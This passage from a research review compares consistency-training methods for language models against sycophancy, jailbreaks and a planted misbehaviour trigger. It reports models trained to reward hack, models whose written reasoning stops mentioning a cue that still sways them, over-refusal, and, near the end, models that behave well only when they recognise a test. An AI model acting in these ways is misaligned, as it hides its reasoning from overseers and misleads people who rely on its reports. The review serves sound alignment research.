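Han and colleagues also reversed the roles of the two prompts. The frozen copy received an extra safety fact, such as that toddlers should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, while the model in training received only the user's request for a recipe. OPCT taught the model to bring up such facts unprompted, including in subject areas not covered in training. It did better than ordinary fine-tuning on two of three models and equally well on the third. This shows that the frozen copy's prompt has to be better than the one given to the model in training, but not necessarily shorter.

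### Matching only how often the model follows the cue

BCT trains the model to reproduce a response to a prompt that had no cue, and such a response never mentions one. The model may therefore learn not to mention a cue that still influences its answer. Imran, Gupta and colleagues found this effect in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026). On questions where the cue had changed the model's answer, BCT substantially reduced how often the written reasoning mentioned the cue, both for the trained cue and on average for untrained ones. This makes sycophancy harder to detect by reading the model's reasoning.

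Their alternative, rate matching, samples 128 responses to each of the two prompts and records only whether each response gives the suggested answer. Let p_w be the share that does so under the wrapped prompt and p_c the share under the clean one. With T equal to 1 for a response that follows the cue and 0 for one that does not, each response to the wrapped prompt earns the reward

r = −(p_w − p_c)(T − p_w)

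If the model follows the cue 40% of the time and would give the same answer 5% of the time without it, a response that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and a response that does not follow it earns 0.35 × 0.4 = +0.14. The reward is zero when the two rates are equal. It does not depend on how the model reasons or whether it mentions the cue.

Imran and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b on one cue, an argument for a wrong answer, then tested them on six cues using much harder questions. BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue more than rate matching did. On the five untrained cues, the methods did equally well with Llama. With gpt-oss-20b, rate matching lowered the average effect but BCT did not, mainly because BCT made the model more likely to defend a wrong answer planted in its previous turn. Rate matching mostly preserved the models' mentions of the cue, except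 for the trained cue on gpt-oss-20b. Neither method significantly changed accuracy on questions without a cue.

Some of these switches happen by chance, because the researchers compared one random response to each prompt. If BCT removes many of the switches that the cue caused, a larger share of the remaining ones will be accidental, and the model had no reason to mention the cue in those. This could explain part of the fall in mentions, though probably not all of it on gpt-oss-20b, where BCT barely changed the average number of switches on untrained cues.

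Rate matching used only 64 questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000 to have a significant effect. But rate matching samples 128 responses to each of two prompts per question, or 16,384 responses in total, so it needs less data but more computation. In principle, the method also works without a clean prompt, by pulling the rates under several prompts towards their average. That could help with the order of answer choices, which BCT cannot handle, but Imran and colleagues did not test it.

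### Attention and MLP states

ACT matches the activations that pass from layer to layer. Gautam, Shah and colleagues tried matching what happens within a layer in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026). Each layer has an attention part, which sets how much each token draws on each earlier one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then processes each token separately.

Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares the attention weights under the two prompts, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It aims to stop the cue from drawing attention away from the question. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) penalises any difference in direction between the states inside the MLP under the two prompts, measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity. It freezes the MLP's weights and adjusts only the attention part, so that the MLP receives information that the cue has not distorted.

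The table gives average results for five models with 4 to 27 billion weights. The first two columns show how much of the cue's original effect remained after training. The last column shows how often a model agreed with the user on a set of mostly opinion questions, where 50% would mean no sycophancy.

| Training | Effect left, held-out questions | Effect left, MMLU | Agreement on opinion questions |
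|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| BCT | 78% | 95% | 78% |
| ACT | 4% | 3% | 80% |
| MLPCT | 19% | 10% | 84% |
| AttCT | 2% | 9% | 84% |

All three internal methods nearly eliminated the effect of a suggested answer, and MMLU accuracy on clean questions changed by at most 1.6 points. But the models still agreed with the user on at least 80% of the opinion questions. BCT's lower average on those questions comes almost entirely from Gemma 3 27B, whose agreement fell from 92% to 46%.

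These figures conflict with those of Irpan and colleagues, who found BCT and ACT about equally effective. Both groups trained Gemma 3 4B. In the newer study, ACT cut the cue's effect on MMLU from 52.0 points to 0.1, while BCT left it at 52.4. In Irpan and colleagues' study, both methods raised resistance to about 74%. If a model with 66% accuracy ignored the cue completely and spread its errors evenly over the wrong answers, its resistance would be about 89%, so both methods removed only part of the cue's effect. Irpan and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, which may explain some of the difference.

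AttCT was also the most effective of the methods that Gautam and colleagues tested against jailbreak prompts, lowering the average attack success rate on ClearHarm from 35% to 27%. But on Qwen3-4B, the rate rose from 6% to 27%.

### Where internal matching fails

Matching internal states works only if the two prompts share text that the cue affects. Gautam and colleagues tested attacks that act on the response instead of the prompt, so the states over the prompt are identical and the internal losses have nothing to correct. ACT lowered Llama-3.1-8B's attack rate only from 52% to 50%, and raised Gemma 3 27B's from 36% to 80%. BCT, which trains the output, reduced both to zero.

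A long conversation causes similar problems. After 20 turns in which the user rejected every answer, 62% of Gemma 3 27B's replies to everyday requests sounded highly distressed. BCT reduced this share to zero, while the three internal methods raised it to 85–90%. The clean prompt contained only the original request, so most of the conversation had nothing in the clean prompt to match.

BCT could also remove a trigger that earlier training had created. Three models had learned to behave badly when a particular instruction was present, and they gave misaligned answers 29–40% of the time when researchers restored it. Fine-tuning each model on at most 200 of its own responses without the instruction lowered this rate to nearly zero. It also worked against most paraphrases of the instruction, though a prompt that openly asked for malice still produced some misaligned answers on two of the three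 training sets.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it matches | Largest capability loss reported | Widest generalisation reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | A stored response to the clean prompt | 84 points (MATH-500, after jailbreak training) | From suggested answers to seven other cues |
| ACT | Activations on the prompts' shared ending | 8.8 points (MMLU, after training against attacks on the response) | To new questions and some new jailbreaks |
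| OPCT | Token probabilities, on the model's own responses | 22 points (MATH-500, after jailbreak training) | To attacks adapted to the trained model |
| Rate matching | How often the model follows the cue | None significant | From one cue to five others |
| AttCT and MLPCT | Attention weights; MLP states | 4.3 points (MMLU, after training on long conversations) | To new questions |

The smaller drops in performance for ACT, AttCT and MLPCT were measured on MMLU, a test with short answers, whereas OPCT and BCT were also tested on long mathematical problems. The figures therefore can't be used to rank the methods by how much they reduce performance. No experiment has compared all six methods under the same conditions.

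Other methods are commonly compared with BCT, whose results vary widely. In GPT-3.5, it removed 86% of the effect of the cue used in training, compared with 36–50% in the models Han and colleagues used and an average of only 5% or 22%, depending on the test, in those Gautam and colleagues used. Every group that found BCT weak was proposing a replacement for it, which is a reason to tune BCT properly before concluding that a more complicated method is better. BCT also needs no access to the model's internals, and it works on conversations and responses that losses on those internals cannot handle. OPCT has the best evidence of resisting adaptive attacks, and rate matching is preferable when people rely on the model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour.

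Chua and colleagues, Irpan and colleagues, and Han and colleagues also measured resistance only to wrong suggestions. During training, Chua and colleagues picked the suggested answer at random, but the other two groups always chose a wrong one. A model that learned to reject every suggestion would do well on such tests.

All of these methods use the model's behaviour on some prompt, usually the clean one, as the standard. If that behaviour is unsafe, the training could make the model consistently unsafe, so Irpan and colleagues filtered their jailbreak data. Africa and Mani found that consistency training can reinforce misalignment that a model already has.

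## When consistency training makes a model worse

Africa and Mani generalised the worry that training might copy bad behaviour. They hypothesised that consistency training favours whatever a model does steadily across rewordings, repeated samples or answer formats, whether or not the behaviour is good or the answer is true. Training should therefore make faults that come and go with the prompt rarer, and faults that appear every time more common.

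*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for training with majority votes. Models that initially refused most harmful requests almost always refused more of them after training. The evidence that initially compliant models become more compliant is weaker, since compliance rose in only one of three such cases.

### Models trained to misbehave

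Natural faults are hard to measure, so Africa and Mani first fine-tuned open models to misbehave in four ways:

- Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without really doing it. The models learned from about 1,000 examples of cheating, then faced 24 tasks that offered chances to cheat, such as choosing a lenient grader.
- Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows from training on something narrow. Here the models learned to give subtly risky financial advice, then answered open questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world.
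- Spurious correlation means relying on a misleading pattern. In the training reviews of restaurants, the word "ambiance" always came with a positive rating. The test reviews reversed the pattern.
- Sycophancy came from about 20 arithmetic problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. In the test, the user's answer was wrong.

The researchers then applied seven consistency methods to these models. Five of them have the faulty model write new training answers:

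- Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one whose words the model finds most probable on average.
- Diverse decoding produces three answers by different decoding procedures, and a separate ranking model picks one.
- Multi-view consistency asks for an answer in three formats and keeps the plain version if it agrees with at least one of the others.
- Self-refinement has the model draft an answer and then improve it.
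- Self-rewarding has the model grade its own answer from 0 to 5 and puts the grade in front of it.

The other two methods were ACT, which matches activations, and a version of BCT. According to the formula in Africa and Mani's appendix, their BCT compares token probabilities where the clean and wrapped texts overlap. Chua and colleagues instead used the ordinary loss on a stored response, so results for one version may not hold for the other.

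The experiments used five models with 7 to 20 billion weights and two with 70 billion. Africa and Mani count 602 runs in total, which allows for only 80 ACT and BCT runs combined. Their tables list 80 runs for each, so the true total may be 682.

### Less reward hacking, more sycophancy

The first row gives the average rate of misbehaviour before consistency training. The other rows give the average change, in percentage points, for the smaller models. In the control, the model trained on its own answers without selection.

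| Training | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate before | 76.1% | 18.0% | 40.3% | 77.6% |
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
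| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Control | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

All seven methods reduced reward hacking on average, and six of the seven increased sycophancy. ACT and BCT produced the largest reductions and the largest increases. Results varied so much between runs that Africa and Mani relied mainly on the share of runs in which misbehaviour fell. That share was 72% for emergent misalignment, 63% for reward hacking, 50% for spurious correlation and 25% for sycophancy.

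They explain the contrast by how much each fault varies. A sycophantic model gives much the same praise and confirmation every time, whereas a reward-hacking model cheats in many different ways. As evidence, they compared the training answers that an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model gave to the same prompts. The KL divergence between the answers was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But this comparison between two models doesn't directly measure how much either model's answers vary when its prompt changes.

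### How far to trust the averages

Most of the average rise in sycophancy from the five answer-writing methods came from one model. The methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B, which had no chat training, but changed it by −0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. The average rise across all five smaller models was about 4.1 points, so the other three must have averaged a rise of about 0.3 points. Diverse decoding reduced sycophancy by 6 to 11 points in three of the five models.

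Africa and Mani conclude that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, strongly protects against this effect. The comparison supports this conclusion for one pair of models. It also means the main result applies more to developers who fine-tune a pretrained model directly than to those who start from a finished chat model.

The effect may be less regular than the count of runs suggests. Africa and Mani count any run in which sycophancy stayed the same as a rise, and some models may have started so close to 100% sycophancy that they could hardly get worse. Their significance tests also treat the 174 sycophancy runs as independent, although the runs reuse a much smaller set of faulty starting models.

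The results for ACT and BCT have a different problem. After training, the ACT models averaged 28.2% on MMLU and the BCT models 25.7%, where guessing would give 25%. On GPQA, which also has four options per question, they scored 5.0% and 1.5%. Scores so far below chance suggest that the models often failed to give a usable answer. Such a model may stop cheating because it can no longer carry out the cheat, or fail to correct a user because it can no longer do the arithmetic.

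The other five methods left MMLU accuracy at about 52%, according to one of Africa and Mani's tables. In another table, which breaks the scores down by model and appears to cover the same runs, the average is only about 33%. Neither table gives scores from before consistency training, so it is unclear how much damage the methods did. The large reductions in reward hacking are therefore weak evidence that ACT or BCT would help a working model.

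### Choosing the highest-scoring answer

Africa and Mani also offer a theory of when selecting answers should help or harm. Suppose a method samples k answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, such as the model's own confidence. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is misaligned. Their proposition states that

- if η(s) rises with the score, selection makes misaligned answers more common;
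- if η(s) falls with the score, selection makes them less common;
- in either case, the effect grows or stays the same as k increases.

Suppose that half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one, and that 60% of the high-scoring answers are sycophantic but only 40% of the low-scoring ones. A random answer is then sycophantic 50% of the time. With three samples, at least one gets a high score with probability 1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8, so the selected answer is sycophantic with probability

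7/8 × 60% + 1/8 × 40% = 57.5%

With 16 samples, the figure is almost exactly 60%. If the two percentages were swapped, selecting from three samples would lower the rate to 42.5%. If both were 50%, selection would not change the rate.

The highest of k scores tends to be higher than a single random score, so if higher scores go with more misalignment, picking the highest score selects for more misalignment.

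The example also shows that selection can never push the rate above the highest value of η or below the lowest, however many answers the method samples. A developer can therefore use the proposition as a check before training, by sampling some answers, scoring and judging them, and seeing whether the high-scoring ones are worse.

### Why the theory did not explain the results

Africa and Mani made this check and found that η was nearly flat. In most cases, the rate of misalignment varied by less than 10 percentage points between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring answers. For example, it stayed between 47% and 56% for reward hacking in the 70-billion-parameter chat model. Selection alone therefore could not produce changes as large as the 27.7-point drop from diverse decoding.

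They also varied the number of samples when training the reward-hacking version of Llama-3.1-8B. More samples did not consistently strengthen the effect, which they should have done if selection were responsible. Self-rewarding and diverse decoding reduced reward hacking most with a single sample, which leaves nothing to select. Self-confidence did best with four samples, but one sample was nearly as good. With diverse decoding, choosing from two or four samples made reward hacking more common.

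These effect sizes are hard to interpret. Africa and Mani give a starting rate of 22.8%, but the reported fall in a related experiment with the same stated starting rate is 39%, which cannot be in percentage points. Elsewhere they put this model's starting rate at about 76%. The comparison between sample sizes is still informative if all the figures use the same scale.

The proposition also covers few of the methods they tested. It assumes the answers are independent samples from one distribution, which is true of self-confidence but not of diverse decoding. In the main experiments, self-rewarding generated only one answer per prompt, and self-refinement and multi-view consistency did not select the highest-scoring answer. A flat η is therefore evidence against selection by score as the cause, but it doesn't rule out effects from filtering or rewriting answers.

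### Training on unselected answers

As a control, Africa and Mani trained the faulty model on its own answers, without any consistency method. The model wrote one answer to each prompt, always choosing the most probable next token. They ran the control on four of the five smaller models, with five seeds each.

Reward hacking fell by an average of 7.1 points, more than with three of the five answer-writing methods. It fell in 14 of the 20 runs, and emergent misalignment fell in 16, though the average drop in misalignment was less than a point. Sycophancy hardly changed, falling by an average of 0.7 points. Africa and Mani infer that training on self-written answers is enough to suppress unstable faults, while selecting or refining the answers contributes to the rise in sycophancy.

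The first inference has better support than the second. When the researchers compared runs with the same model and seed, only multi-view consistency raised sycophancy significantly more than the control did (by 7.2 points, p = 0.042), and they did not correct that result for multiple comparisons. Most of the other methods also differed from the control by sampling their answers with some randomness. Africa and Mani point out that self-refinement still raised sycophancy, even though it starts from a draft written without randomness, as in the control. However, self-refinement trains the model on the improved version, which it samples randomly.

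In another experiment, a separate reward model, trained to score the quality of answers, picked the best of several. Sycophancy still rose on average, though by only 1.5 points, and it fell in just 2 of 20 runs. Reward hacking fell by 6.2 points on average, close to the drop in the control.

### A shift in the training data

Africa and Mani propose that the main cause is a shift in the training distribution. The answers used for training differ as a group from what the faulty model would normally write, and fine-tuning moves the whole model towards them. If P is the model's usual distribution of answers to a prompt x and Q is the distribution of training answers, the size of the shift is

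E[ KL( Q(· | x) ‖ P(· | x) ) ]

averaged over prompts. For example, a request to improve a draft may lead the model to write longer and more careful answers. Training on them could change how it responds to every prompt, even if the method never chose between a good answer and a bad one.

An experiment by Africa and Mani gives some support for this. They replaced half of the training answers for the reward-hacking Llama-3.1-8B with answers from another model. When the replacements came from an 8-billion-weight Llama without the reward-hacking training, the reduction in reward hacking grew from 19.5% to 39.0%. When they came from a stronger 70-billion-weight chat model, the reduction shrank from 24.9% to 2.4%. The source of the answers mattered a great deal, and a stronger model was not a better source. The starting figures of 19.5% and 24.9% should be the same, since neither involved answers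 from another model, so differences of about 5 points could be noise.

This explanation is incomplete, as Africa and Mani acknowledge. The formula gives the size of a shift but not whether it will make the model better or worse. It also gives a shift of zero when the training answers are ordinary samples from the model itself. For a single unselected sample to cause a large change, something else must make the answers differ from ordinary samples, such as less random sampling or a length limit. The researchers would need to vary these one at a time to find the cause.

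The results also varied with model size. At 70 billion weights, the answer-writing methods increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by an average of 23.0 points, and reduced emergent misalignment in all ten, by an average of 22.2. Sycophancy rose by an average of 8.2 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat more coherently, which would make cheating a steady behaviour that training strengthens. This explanation fits their hypothesis, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result. Each combination of model and method had only one seed, so the reversal needs repeating. A stronger test would be to measure how steady a fault is before training and predict from that whether training will increase or reduce it.

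The faulty models also became more willing to answer harmful requests. On StrongREJECT, a test where higher scores mean more help with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores increased in 489 of 494 runs. One passage in the appendix has the scale reversed and describes this as an improvement in safety.

### Why earlier studies found less sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues found that ACT and BCT made models less sycophantic, which seems to contradict these results. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary chat models that usually answered clean prompts well, so the models learned to copy good behaviour. Africa and Mani started with models that were already sycophantic and often showed this fault even on clean prompts.

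The experiment in which Gautam and colleagues removed a learned trigger also fits the reply, because their models behaved well without the trigger and BCT could train them to copy that behaviour.

The reply is less convincing for Africa and Mani's own ACT and BCT runs. In their example of a clean prompt, the user asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 without proposing an answer. The model has nothing to agree with, so its response cannot be sycophantic in the sense that the test measures. The loss of general ability could explain the rise in sycophancy at least as well. The reply is more convincing for the answer-writing methods if their prompts included answers proposed by users, as the original sycophancy training did.

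### Evasive answers and rigid ones

Consistency training can also harm a model that behaves well at the start. Pres and colleagues, who argue for training models to be self-consistent, discuss several ways this could happen.

A model can avoid contradicting itself by answering every hard question with "it depends", but such answers are unhelpful. Pres and colleagues suggest the same safeguard they propose against collapse, which is to train on an ordinary objective alongside the consistency score. In this case, the ordinary objective would reward helpful and specific answers. Alternatively, developers could add consistency training after the ordinary training, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

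The second remedy limits the change without rewarding helpfulness, so its effect depends on how strongly the developer trains. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini against jailbreaks with BCT, some settings preserved more helpfulness but blocked fewer attacks. They chose a setting using a score that combined helpfulness and resistance to attacks, so part of the over-refusal reflects that choice.

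Consistency training can also make a model too rigid. Some differences between prompts should change the answer, and a model that has learned to ignore context may miss them. Irpan and colleagues warn that their tests may not have detected such a loss of attention to detail. Pres and colleagues accept that consistency could harm tasks that need flexibility, and say that only experiments can show when it does. They add that in high-stakes work, a model that explains its own behaviour reliably may be worth some loss of accuracy.

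The framework from Pres and colleagues lets a developer require the same answer for users with the same stated preferences, and different answers where the users' values call for them. But the developer then has to decide which differences matter. Pres and colleagues expect language models to help with this, which is plausible for paraphrases of a factual question but less clear for advice, where a detail that looks irrelevant may change what the user needs.

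Gautam and colleagues found this rigidity when they gave a model biographical facts that could lead it to adopt the persona of a harmful historical figure. MLPCT, which matches states inside the model's layers, stopped it from adopting such personas. But according to a post about the work by Gautam, Shah and colleagues, the model also lost its ability to engage constructively with biographical facts about harmless people. BCT prevented the harmful personas without this side effect.

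The same post describes a different kind of overgeneralisation, in which the model trained with BCT to stay calm under repeated rejection became worse at refusing jailbreak requests. The researchers suggest that it had learned to keep engaging, as it should with a frustrating user, even when it should refuse a dangerous request.

### Consistent deception

Pres and colleagues also consider whether consistency training could help a model deceive people. If developers use human feedback to judge consistency, a model may learn to give explanations that merely sound convincing. Pres and colleagues recommend using such feedback sparingly and not treating it as the final standard.

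A deeper concern is that training a model to be consistent across many situations may lead it to form a single picture of itself, including how people train and test it, because this is an efficient way to stay consistent. Such a model could be better at recognising tests and behaving well only when observed. Its answers could be consistent with each other and still hide how it would behave outside those tests.

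Pres and colleagues don't think this defeats their case. They expect a model that describes its own behaviour reliably to be easier to oversee, and suggest that it might report an intention to deceive. They also argue that deception becomes harder to sustain as developers check more kinds of consistency. Both replies depend on the checks covering situations where the model would behave badly, because a model that behaves well only during tests will pass every check that looks like a test.

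By contrast, Africa and Mani hypothesize that deceptive scheming is a coherent, goal-directed fault, the type that consistency training should strengthen. They did not test this, and Pres and colleagues support their view with argument rather than experiment.
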